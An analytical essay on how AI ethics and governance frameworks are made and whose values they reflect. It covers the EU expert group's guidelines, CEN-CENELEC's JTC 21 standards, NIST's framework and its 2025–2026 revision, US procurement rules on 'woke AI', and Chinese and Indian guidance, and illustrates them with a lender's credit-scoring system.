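- Commenters asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs.
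- The draft aimed at trustworthy AI "made in Europe". Commenters found this too narrow, since a European applicant can also be refused by American software, and the group extended the guidelines to all AI used in Europe.
- Critics objected that trust belongs between people. The group added a paragraph explaining that trustworthiness also concerns the people and processes around a system, which answers one of the questions Michele Loi had asked.

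Commenters had the most influence where they agreed with one another. The consultation did not settle whether the draft was too gloomy about AI or whether it should discuss machines with human-level general intelligence, because commenters and members were both divided on these questions.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also dropped beneficence, or "do good", which was the first of five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The final text has four. Beneficence would have required the lender to design a system that improves people's wellbeing, whereas the principle of preventing harm mostly requires it not to make them worse off. But the group also strengthened the text in places. None of the draft's ten requirements dealt with society or the environment as a whole, but one of the final seven does.

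In the draft, the group also promised worked examples in four areas, including insurance premiums. The insurance example would have been useful to a lender because insurers also score people by risk. Smuha explains that the group wanted to try out its assessment list on a few such cases before publishing it but ran out of time, so the trial came after publication. The group had nine months for the guidelines and was also working on a second report. According to the European Commission, organisations gave feedback through a survey and interviews until 1 December 2019, before the group issued its final assessment list.

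### What happened to the "red lines"

The best-known dispute was over "red lines", uses of AI that the group might have ruled out altogether. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define them. They held workshops and came up with several, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger said that industry members then pressed to have the phrase removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, BEUC's representative, attributed its removal to the head of DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment to the journalists.

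The phrase was already missing from the December public draft, although this account could suggest that it was removed later. The draft covers all four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns", with a note that the members "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raise concerns. The group must therefore have dropped the phrase in its private discussions. The 500 commenters never saw a version with red lines in it, so they could not defend them.

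The two public versions still differ on what an organisation may do:

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place of the critical concerns | In the chapter on rights and principles | At the end, after examples of AI's opportunities |
| Scoring of citizens | Governments should "never" score citizens systematically, though a later section is less strict | Acceptable only with a clear justification and proportionate, fair measures |
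| Long-term risks | A subsection on artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AI | A footnote |
| Conflicts between principles | "No set way" to deal with them | Some rights are absolute, and a system should not go ahead in a form that allows no acceptable trade-off |

The final text is weaker on scoring citizens but stronger on trade-offs. Its rule that some systems should not go ahead came out of the public consultation and is fairly close to a red line. But a red line specifies the forbidden use in advance, while the general rule relies on someone noticing that no acceptable trade-off exists, usually the organisation that wants to use the system. A government planning to score its citizens could probably write a justification under the general rule, but it would have found the word "never" hard to get around.

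The evidence about who removed the red lines comes mostly from two members who wanted to keep them. Their account is plausible, since companies have an interest in avoiding bans, but the disagreement was not simply between industry and everyone else. Bergmann, who helped to write the red lines, worked for a company. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns about long-term risks stayed in. Smuha recalls that members' positions on the most controversial points, such as general AI and beneficence, often did not follow their stakeholder groups.

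### Was it ethics washing?

Metzinger defines "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and he thought the guidelines were an example of it. In extracts from his commentary reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He had signed the guidelines, and he also calls them the best in the world on the subject.

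There is some evidence of delay, though it seems to have been short. The group's second task was to advise the Commission on policy, including new laws. Klöver and Fanta report that it suspended this work in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines, which suited companies that saw little need for stricter laws. In June 2019 the same group published its policy recommendations, asking the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI that can significantly affect people's lives. By the time Smuha's article appeared that summer, Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised AI legislation. The AI Act followed in 2024 and banned social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list.

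The guidelines therefore did not replace regulation, though some companies may have hoped they would. Officials can use a debate to prepare a law even when companies join it to delay one. Smuha adds that the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, and that such groups cannot make binding rules anyway, so critics who wanted a law should have complained to the Commission.

Metzinger wanted to move the discussion to universities. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports his call to take it "out of the hands of the industry", and in his slides he proposes spending 12.5% of the planned investment on a European ethics hub and a network across universities. As a university philosopher, he had a stake in this proposal. It might also have helped less than he expected, since two academics had opposed the section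 he cared about.

*AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, defended the process. It described the group that wrote the guidelines as "very diverse", with members from all types of backgrounds, and praised the plan to test the guidelines in practice before finalising them. The group was diverse in nationality, sex and profession, but a diverse group does not necessarily balance the interests at stake. A panel of 52 bankers from 28 countries, for example, would be diverse in some respects but could still have no one to represent loan applicants.

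In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020) looked at more than the number of seats. Examining the group's policy recommendations rather than its ethics guidelines, he found problems with its framing of the issues, representation and expertise. He also criticised its silence about power and infrastructure in the information economy. In lending, addressing these would mean asking who owns the data and computers that every scoring system depends on, as well as whether each system is fair. Even a group with many civil society members might not ask about ownership. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* was milder. The digital rights organisation, which had a member in the group, supported the guidelines' aims but stressed that they could only be a first step.

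### NIST, the OECD and UNESCO

NIST staff wrote the framework over 18 months, without a committee of fixed membership. More than 240 organisations contributed, including companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. NIST published the comments it received and its successive drafts, so outsiders can look up what a particular bank or campaign group asked for and check whether the text changed in that direction.

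NIST's framework changed between drafts. In the first full draft, in March 2022, NIST sorted the characteristics of trustworthiness into three classes. Accuracy and robustness were technical characteristics, privacy and safety were socio-technical ones, and fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles. The final version put the characteristics in a single list of seven. This put fairness on the same level as security, so a lender has less excuse for treating it as secondary to the engineering. But we can't tell from the drafts whose comments persuaded NIST, or whether its staff would have made the change anyway.

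The figure of 240 organisations counts a trade association with hundreds of corporate members the same as a charity with three employees, and it doesn't measure how much each of them wrote. Few people who were refused loans will have known that there was a draft to comment on. Still, NIST made the decisions itself, so people at least know who is responsible for them.

Governments made the final decisions at the OECD and UNESCO. The OECD brought together more than 50 people from governments, business, trade unions, civil society and academia to prepare its principles, which ministers adopted in May 2019. UNESCO appointed 24 experts, consulted the public online and then had government delegates negotiate the text in 2021. Governments have a better claim to speak for loan applicants than a software company does, at least where applicants can vote. But governments also have their own interests,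 since many buy AI for policing or want their AI industries to grow.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

The European standards have more legal weight than any of these texts except the AI Act, and it is harder to find out who writes them. CEN and CENELEC draft the standards for the Act in a committee called JTC 21. Neither organisation publishes a list of participants, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting or who those people work for.

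In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct the committee's membership. Its report *Bias baked in* identified 143 people, mainly by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

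The campaigners acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they could not confirm every person's membership. They see no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants can win clients by advertising their seats, so they may be more likely to mention it than trade unionists, who have less to gain.

The committee's own inclusiveness survey in 2025 had a firmer basis, because the committee knew who was eligible to respond. Of those 195 people, 146 (75%) did. People who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer, so the quarter who didn't may differ from those who did.

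The survey's total also helps show how far wrong the campaigners' count could be. If the committee had 195 members, including all of the 143, then 52 remain unidentified. The business share would be 40% (78 of 195) if none of the 52 worked for companies or consultancies, and 67% (130 of 195) if all of them did. The civil society share would be between 7% and 33%, reaching 33% only if all 52 came from civil society. Business was therefore very probably the largest group, but the count does not prove that it had a majority.

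In its reply to the campaigners' questions, the Commission acknowledged that industry still provided most of the participants, called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society had clearly more experts involved than in work on other safety laws. The technical nature of the standards is a reasonable defence of involving many engineers in deciding how to log errors, but a weaker one when the question is how many good applicants a lender may refuse, because knowing how to build a scoring system does not make anyone an expert on that.

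### How companies can gain more influence than their seats suggest

The experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the text and try to reach consensus. National standards bodies such as Germany's DIN then each agree a position in committee and vote on the text. A company can therefore influence a standard at both stages, and a multinational with offices in five member states can do so through five national bodies, while a rival with one office can join only one.

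Some national bodies publish their lists of members, so the figures for them do not depend on LinkedIn. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry makes up more than half of the French AI committee and civil society makes up 4%. In the British committee, which still takes part in European standards work, two of the 89 members come from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members come from industry.

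Small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests are each represented by an EU-funded organisation that has a right to take part at European level, even without the backing of a national body. These organisations can speak in the working groups but cannot vote.

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. Their accounts suggest that counting heads may understate the influence of large companies:

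- One expert had seen people from seven countries support the same point, only to realise that "they all have the same line manager".
- An officer in a national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.
- Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that drafting often starts from an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and so set the terms of the discussion.
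- Someone from a non-profit organisation waited nine months just to get access to the documents.

Microsoft employees also regularly lead at least three national delegations. This gives Microsoft less power than it might seem to, because a leader has to present the position the national committee agreed on. But one member of JTC 21 thought that how people present a position matters a lot, since someone can support a proposal without conviction or ask for clarification at a convenient moment.

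Most of these witnesses are critics of the process, and the campaigners chose whom to interview. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, is an exception, but he too agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". Interviewees from civil society also said that their work in the groups was making a difference, which is surprising given the count of 9%.

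### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about the EU's institutions. The campaign group argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards, partly because the EU's Court of Justice had treated them as part of EU law in a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

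In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission had decided to assess the final standards itself, without the outside consultants it had used for other laws. But it described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and said it could not interfere with the technical content as long as a standard met the law's requirements.

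This answer assumes that technical content can be cleanly separated from value judgements. Whether a provider should test for bias before or after training a model is probably a technical question, but the acceptable gap between two groups of applicants is a value judgement, even though it is expressed as a number.

The reply also shows a gap in the monitoring. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have made sure that small businesses and civil society can take part. When the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission's digital department answered that it neither held nor had access to documents showing them, so it relies on the standards bodies' own description of their balance. The Commission fairly notes that the campaigners could have asked it to review this answer and did not.

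In November 2026, when the first of the AI standards was already in use, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make their development more transparent.

### One standard from request to publication

That first standard, prEN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to make sure it keeps meeting the Act's requirements. The lender's software company would use it to decide, for instance, who approves changes to the model and who handles complaints.

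The dispute about the European standard began before it was drafted. Interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, instead of writing its own. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing the European one. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act because, as Hallensleben put it, the standard concerns an organisation and its processes, while the Act concerns products. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, following the international standard where they could and departing from it where they had to.

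The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay because they prefer to keep standards at the international level, where they face fewer critics. This is only a suspicion, and uncertainty about the rules is also a disadvantage for companies that sell in Europe. Whatever the companies wanted, the delay affected loan applicants, because the late standards helped postpone the Act's high-risk requirements.

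The finished draft failed its first vote among the national bodies, so CEN and CENELEC could not use their shortcut of skipping the final vote. The drafters presumably had to revise the text and win over the national bodies in another round before the standard was published and the Commission cited it in October 2026.

A failed vote shows that the national bodies can stop a draft, but not whose objections prevailed. One body may have voted no because the draft required too much of small companies, and another because it required too little of large ones. The number of comments doesn't settle this either, since the 1,288 on this draft could include a thousand corrections to wording and a few serious disputes about rights. The Commission's decision to cite the standard means that it considers the Act's requirements met, whether or not the objectors were satisfied.

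### Does the membership explain the content?

Critics of these processes often move from the share of seats that companies hold to the claim that the result serves companies. Four decisions allow a rough test of that step:

| Decision | What industry reportedly preferred | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the expert group should name red lines | No red lines | No red lines |
| Which quality management standard Europe should use | ISO/IEC 42001 | A separate European standard |
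| What "risk" should mean in the European standards | ISO/IEC's definition, which covers risks to the organisation | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| How strict the standards should be | Good practice rather than enforceable requirements | Enforceable requirements, but the provider sets the acceptable level of risk |

Industry got its way on the first, lost on the second and third, and got part of what it wanted on the fourth. The dispute about "risk" was important because ISO/IEC's definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights, an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory. Nobody had challenged the definition at the international level, where, according to the interviewees, almost all participants work for large technology companies. People challenged it in JTC 21 because the standards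 there had to support a law.

Industry did worst where the Act contained a clear answer. The Act defines risk in terms of harm to people and requires a quality management system that serves the Act's own purposes, so experts who opposed the international texts could point to the law, and the Commission agreed with them. In 2018 no AI law settled whether some uses should be banned, and the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so participants had to rely on their own values on both questions. Four cases are far too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a committee's makeup matters most on questions that legislators have left open.

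Even those questions may have explanations other than membership. Hallensleben notes that standards bodies tend to regulate processes more than outcomes, and they did so long before they worked on AI. A committee with equal numbers of companies and consumer groups might also have declined to set one acceptable error rate for every kind of system, if only because its members could not agree on a number.

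Seat counts can also misclassify people. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* points out that Access Now, which counts as civil society, receives funding from technology companies. Its policy analyst Daniel Leufer replied that Access Now had still criticised industry's dominance of the expert group and pushed for red lines. The funding might have made no difference, or it might have softened criticism made inside the group. Consultants on JTC 21 are harder to classify because they do not have to disclose who pays them. A consultant who argues for looser bias tests might be working for a bank, a software company or no particular client.

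A better approach would be to trace individual amendments. If researchers could see that a software company proposed a looser test for bias, that a consumer group opposed it and that the looser version went into the standard, they would have evidence of influence and not just of attendance. They can attempt this with NIST's framework, because NIST published the comments and the drafts. For JTC 21 they would need the minutes, the working documents and the names of the consultants' clients, the records Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to open.

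## What happens when governments disagree about the values?

In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its framework. The instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policies.

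### The draft of December 2026

NIST took more than sixteen months to publish a draft. It acknowledged the instruction in the online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which in August 2026 still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released the successor for public comment as "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". The diagram accompanying the announcement has the same four functions.

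"SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the administration had taken up in the autumn. Robles (2026) reported the order on 29 September in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. NIST last changed its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), the next day, so the new name probably follows the order. The term doesn't seem limited to machines cleverer than people, since the picture on that page still has icons for health, energy, cars and manufacturing, and it would presumably cover a lender's scoring system too.

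### Which passages does the instruction touch?

Read literally, the instruction applies to little of version 1.0. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" don't appear in the chapter on trustworthiness or in the four functions. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI covers both subjects more fully, listing "information integrity" and environmental impacts among its twelve risks, but the Action Plan names only the framework.

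NIST could also read the instruction broadly and remove the ideas along with the words. The two readings lead to quite different texts:

| Passage in version 1.0 | What it covers | If NIST removes only the words | If NIST removes the ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern 3 | Priority for "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing risk | Priority for accessibility | Only the item on who oversees the system |
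| Govern 3.1 | Decisions informed by a diverse team, with demographics as the first example | A team with varied disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds | A team with varied professional skills |
| Map 1.2 | People from several disciplines, who reflect "demographic diversity" and broad expertise | Several disciplines and broad expertise | The same |
| Map 1.1 | Effects on people, organisations, society and "the planet" | Unchanged | The same list without the planet |
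| Measure 2.12 | The environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing models | Unchanged | Nothing, or local effects such as water use |
| Fairness section | "Equality and equity", harmful bias, discrimination and existing disparities | Equality, harmful bias, discrimination and disparities | Equality, discrimination and statistical bias |

The loss in Govern 3.1 could matter more than it seems. The lender's team might consist of an economist, a lawyer and a software engineer who have all always been paid a monthly salary. Their disciplines and expertise vary, but they might all fail to notice that the application form has no good way to enter seasonal income. Demographic diversity would improve the odds that someone noticed, but would not guarantee it.

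Equality and equity can also conflict. A lender that requires two years of payslips from everyone treats all applicants equally. A lender concerned with equity would notice that cleaners and farm workers often can't produce payslips, and might accept bank records instead. If only "equality" remained, the lender could defend the payslip rule more easily, although the warning about worsening existing disparities would still count against the rule.

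The broad reading could also affect NIST's three kinds of bias. The Action Plan doesn't define diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but an executive order that President Trump signed the same day lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI in AI. NIST's systemic and human-cognitive bias are broader ideas, but a cautious official might cut both and keep only statistical bias. The lender would then still look for gaps in its data, but it would have less reason to ask whether its own past decisions had caused them.

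*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that companies that rely on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to protect against the deleted risks. They are free to do so because the framework is voluntary, and a lender can keep using version 1.0. American law also still forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, whatever NIST publishes. The change would matter most to a small lender that copies NIST's list into its own policy without checking anything else.

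### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

The executive order sets rules for large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* makes it national policy to promote "trustworthy AI" and tells agencies to procure only models that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
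- **Ideological neutrality.** The model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

"Trustworthy" therefore has a new meaning in the order. Its two principles cover only a chatbot's answers, while NIST's seven characteristics cover a whole system.

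The second principle covers what developers intend. A developer might therefore violate it by deliberately correcting a model that leans to one side because of the text it learned from, even though the lean itself would not obviously be a violation. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order also acknowledges technical limitations and allows exceptions for national security systems.

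The White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its memorandum to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), presents them as a way to get reliable outputs without "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The memorandum requires vendors to measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists several exemptions, including one for models that a contractor uses only incidentally, for its own administration.

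Merve Hickok (2026) finds these rules weak even by their own standards, because vendors may evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. A vendor that picks its own test of political bias is in much the same position as the software company that picks its own fairness metric.

The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an official asks a chatbot why one district of an American city has so few homeowners. A historically accurate answer might mention the federal maps of the 1930s that graded many black neighbourhoods as hazardous for lending. Describing the maps would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but calling them an example of systemic racism would use a concept that the order classes as DEI. A vendor could train its model to describe the maps without using that term, but many historians would consider the term part of an accurate account.

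### Reasons for and against

The administration's main reason is free speech. The Action Plan calls for government policy that does not interfere with free expression in AI, and for agencies to buy models that reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". On this view, a government framework that lists misinformation as a risk encourages companies to suppress lawful opinions that officials dislike. This worry has some force, since people disagree about what is false, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to guess what officials think.

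The order also cites examples, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, as Google's Gemini did in early 2024. Few people would defend that output as historically accurate. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the president saying more bluntly that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. According to the order, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

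Some critics support the aim but doubt the method. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, call neutrality a worthy goal that does not translate into "concrete, easily enforced public policies". In the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, they add that policing "fair" speech through procurement could raise First Amendment concerns if officials overdo it. Their objection resembles the administration's own complaint about misinformation.

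AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) likens the order to China's state-driven approach. The comparison is partly right, because both governments describe which answers are acceptable. But the American order covers only what agencies buy, so a vendor that dislikes it can sell to everyone else. That option is less useful to a company that depends heavily on federal contracts.

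A third view is that both versions of NIST's framework carry values. The 2023 text treats unequal outcomes and environmental damage as matters that a risk manager should examine. Omitting them would leave both to whoever chose to consider them, which is also a judgement about what matters. The administration is fairly open about this. In the Action Plan, it calls for America's open models to be "founded on American values" and has NIST's AI centre test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It objects to particular values in AI and calls the result of removing them "neutral".

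One version may still be better than the other. Leaving out environmental impact might be sensible in a framework for small scoring models, but it is harder to defend in one for the largest data centres. Such choices have to be argued passage by passage, and calling a version "neutral" doesn't help settle any of them.

### Who may change a consensus document?

People can judge the new values separately from how the government adopted them. For example, someone could prefer the 2023 values and still accept that an elected government may change them.

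NIST described its original process as "consensus-driven", but its staff decided the final text, so the organisations that contributed gained no right to block later changes to it. NIST also calls the framework a "living document" that it will review regularly.

The framework's legal basis limits what the White House can change, though neither side mentions this much. NIST traces the framework to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told the agency to develop and periodically update a voluntary framework with public and private organisations. Congress also listed aspects of trustworthiness that the framework must define, including fairness, bias, privacy and safety. Equity, misinformation and climate change are not on that list. The White House could therefore probably have NIST delete "equity", but NIST could hardly delete fairness unless Congress changed the law.

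Supporters of the instruction can add that the president, unlike those organisations, was elected. Presidents of both parties have also given NIST orders about AI. In 2023 President Biden directed it to write the companion document on generative AI, in an order that also made equity and civil rights part of federal AI policy. President Trump later rescinded that order. Anyone who objects to the 2025 instruction on the grounds that presidents should stay out of technical guidance ought also to object if a future president orders NIST to put "equity" back in.

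NIST took comments on drafts of the 2023 text before it settled the wording, whereas in 2025 the White House decided part of the result before NIST had published anything. People can comment on the new draft, but anyone who asks NIST to keep "equity" is asking its staff to ignore their instructions.

The president seems to have fairly solid authority to order the change, but the change weakens NIST's claim to a consensus. That matters because companies, courts and foreign governments have treated the framework as expert advice. If every new administration edits it, the values in a contract that refers to "the latest version" will change after an election, and a lender that signed one may not notice.

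### China's framework

Chinese cybersecurity bodies published the first version of the country's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It is guidance and not a law. Version 2.0 sorts risks into three groups:

- risks in the technology itself, such as opaque models and poor data
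- risks in its use, such as cyberattacks and false content
- risks that follow from its wide use, such as lost jobs, heavy demand for resources, discrimination and emotional dependence on chatbots

The new version of the Chinese text also added a principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control over AI. The text covers false content, discrimination and the resources AI consumes, all close to subjects the White House told NIST to drop.

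The Chinese framework is less similar to NIST's 2023 text than it looks. The Chinese word *anquan* in its title means both safety and security, and the framework counts threats to national sovereignty and social order as harms. A chatbot that helps people organise a peaceful protest would count as "safe" under NIST's definition, but a Chinese official might well see it as a threat to social order.

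China's binding rules make the values more explicit. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, services for the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state. The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination.

Chinese standards writers have also set numerical thresholds, which most drafters elsewhere avoid. Under a technical document from 2024, a provider keeps one bank of test questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and at most 5% of those in the second. A provider therefore can't comply by making its model refuse every political question. A government that cares enough about the result can clearly set precise thresholds, though it is easier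 to count refusals than to estimate how many good borrowers a lender has turned away.

### India's guidelines

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released its *AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The guidelines are based on seven principles, called *sutras*: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and safety with resilience and sustainability. They are voluntary, and the ministry saw no need for a separate AI law at that point.

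Under India's principle of "Innovation over restraint", responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal. The European expert group set no such priority, and UNESCO's proportionality principle favours caution, because the use of AI must be justified before it begins. If the lender can't tell whether a new system would wrongly refuse more people than its loan officers do, the Indian principle favours a careful launch, while UNESCO's favours waiting until the lender can show that it needs the system.

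The ministry's "Fairness and equity" principle includes the word "equity", which the White House wants NIST to delete. The ministry adapted its principles from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. That report treats AI partly as a way to reach people whom banks have ignored, such as those with no credit history. A lender that avoided mistakes by approving only salaried city residents would do badly on equity by this standard, even if its error rates were equal across groups.

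### Do shared words hide different content?

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The documents also differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered and whom they applied to. Few of the documents came from Africa or South America. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and found that much the same principles were the most common.

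Counts like these don't show the changes described above. If NIST deletes "equity" and keeps "fair", its framework still counts as one that includes fairness. The American order on chatbots and China's 2023 measures would both count as documents that support truthful output, although officials in Washington and Beijing would disagree about whether many answers are true.

The traits that different laws protect are a better guide to what "fair" means in each place:

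| Text | Some of the traits it names |
| --- | --- |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, religion, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Sex, ethnic origin, language, political opinion, property, disability, age |
| China's measures on generative AI | Ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation, health |
| Constitution of India, Article 15 | Religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth |

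Of these texts, only the American one is about lending, and the main Indian rule binds the state, not private lenders. Still, the lists reflect what has divided each society. An American lender that marks down welfare income breaks a rule that specifically forbids it. In India, a lender would do well to check its refusals by caste, a trait missing from the other three lists. A Chinese company that follows China's list would check by region, which could matter to someone who has moved to a city from a poor province.

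The shared terms still have some common meaning. A system that leaks bank statements or can't predict repayment is bad under every framework discussed here, and engineers in four countries could agree on most of the tests. The disagreement is mainly about fairness, what counts as false, and whether the state itself can be harmed. A company that sold its scoring system in all four places could reuse its security tests almost unchanged, but it would have to rerun its fairness tests for different groups, and in some places it might not have the data to do so.

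## Do the frameworks bring affected people's values into decisions?

A lender can adopt any of these frameworks, fill in every form and still choose the cutoff it would have chosen without it. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from asking the people who build and use AI systems what they do, because few organisations let researchers observe their decisions.

### What organisations assess and whom they ask

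The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on 38 interviews about AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The agency interviewed 26 people from companies and public bodies that develop or use AI, and 12 experts. The report covers asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, but not lending.

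None of the developers and users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. The assessment was often informal. One deployer of a system that helps asylum officials search for information on applicants' home countries said that respect for the right to asylum was among the "unspoken premises".

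The interviewees also tended to overlook the rights closest to their own field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social assistance. Similarly, a lender's staff might discuss leaked bank statements at length but not mention that a refused applicant can lose a flat.

The agency lists the measures that interviewees used to reduce risks. Some consulted the data protection authority, lawyers or other public institutions. The list also includes "stakeholder consultations", but it doesn't specify whether these included any of the people the systems make decisions about. One provider had written no internal guidelines on fundamental rights because too few customers had asked about them. By the same reasoning, a company that sells credit scores would write such guidelines when its customers, the lenders, wanted them, regardless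 of what loan applicants wanted.

One deployer of AI in employment said it had learned to choose a fairness metric that it could easily explain to people without technical training, although "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Ease of explanation is a sensible consideration, but it has little to do with which errors matter most to jobseekers.

Sometimes an organisation acted in affected people's interest. A deployer in education realised that its system might underrate the reading ability of children who speak another language at home. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and let schools register these children as second-language learners. This was a good change, but the deployer decided on the children's behalf.

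The agency also spoke to 18 members of the public, six each on education, employment and law enforcement. Some parents worried that a reading test would misjudge a child who stutters or speaks a dialect. One school system's deployer described a letter telling parents that the AI analyses were "completely objective". The system had no formal complaints procedure. In Spain, a participant who had not known that the police used AI to spot false complaints asked, "how am I going to know how to complain?"

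The 38 interviews can show what practitioners think about and what they leave out, but not how common a practice is. The agency had trouble finding people who would talk, and those who agreed may have been more careful than average. But it interviewed them between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's high-risk requirements applied and while many practitioners were waiting for guidance, so some may have improved their assessments since.

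### Who takes part in development

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* compares the benefits of participation described in guidance documents with what companies do. The three researchers read 56 documents from 29 organisations, leaving out companies' own guidance, and found five expected benefits. The most ambitious is shifting decision-making power towards affected people. The others are a better understanding of the setting, earlier warning of risks, more trust, and public scrutiny.

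The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies involve outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. Software companies have consulted outsiders for decades, but their usual methods focus on customers and users. In lending, these are lenders and loan officers rather than loan applicants.

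The survey has some weaknesses. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and relied on respondents' own accounts of their work. However, most questions were about one specific system, which makes it harder for respondents to describe what they intend to do instead of what they did. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025) found a similar gap in another survey. Most practitioners considered diversity and inclusion essential for reducing bias, but their organisations put them into practice inconsistently.

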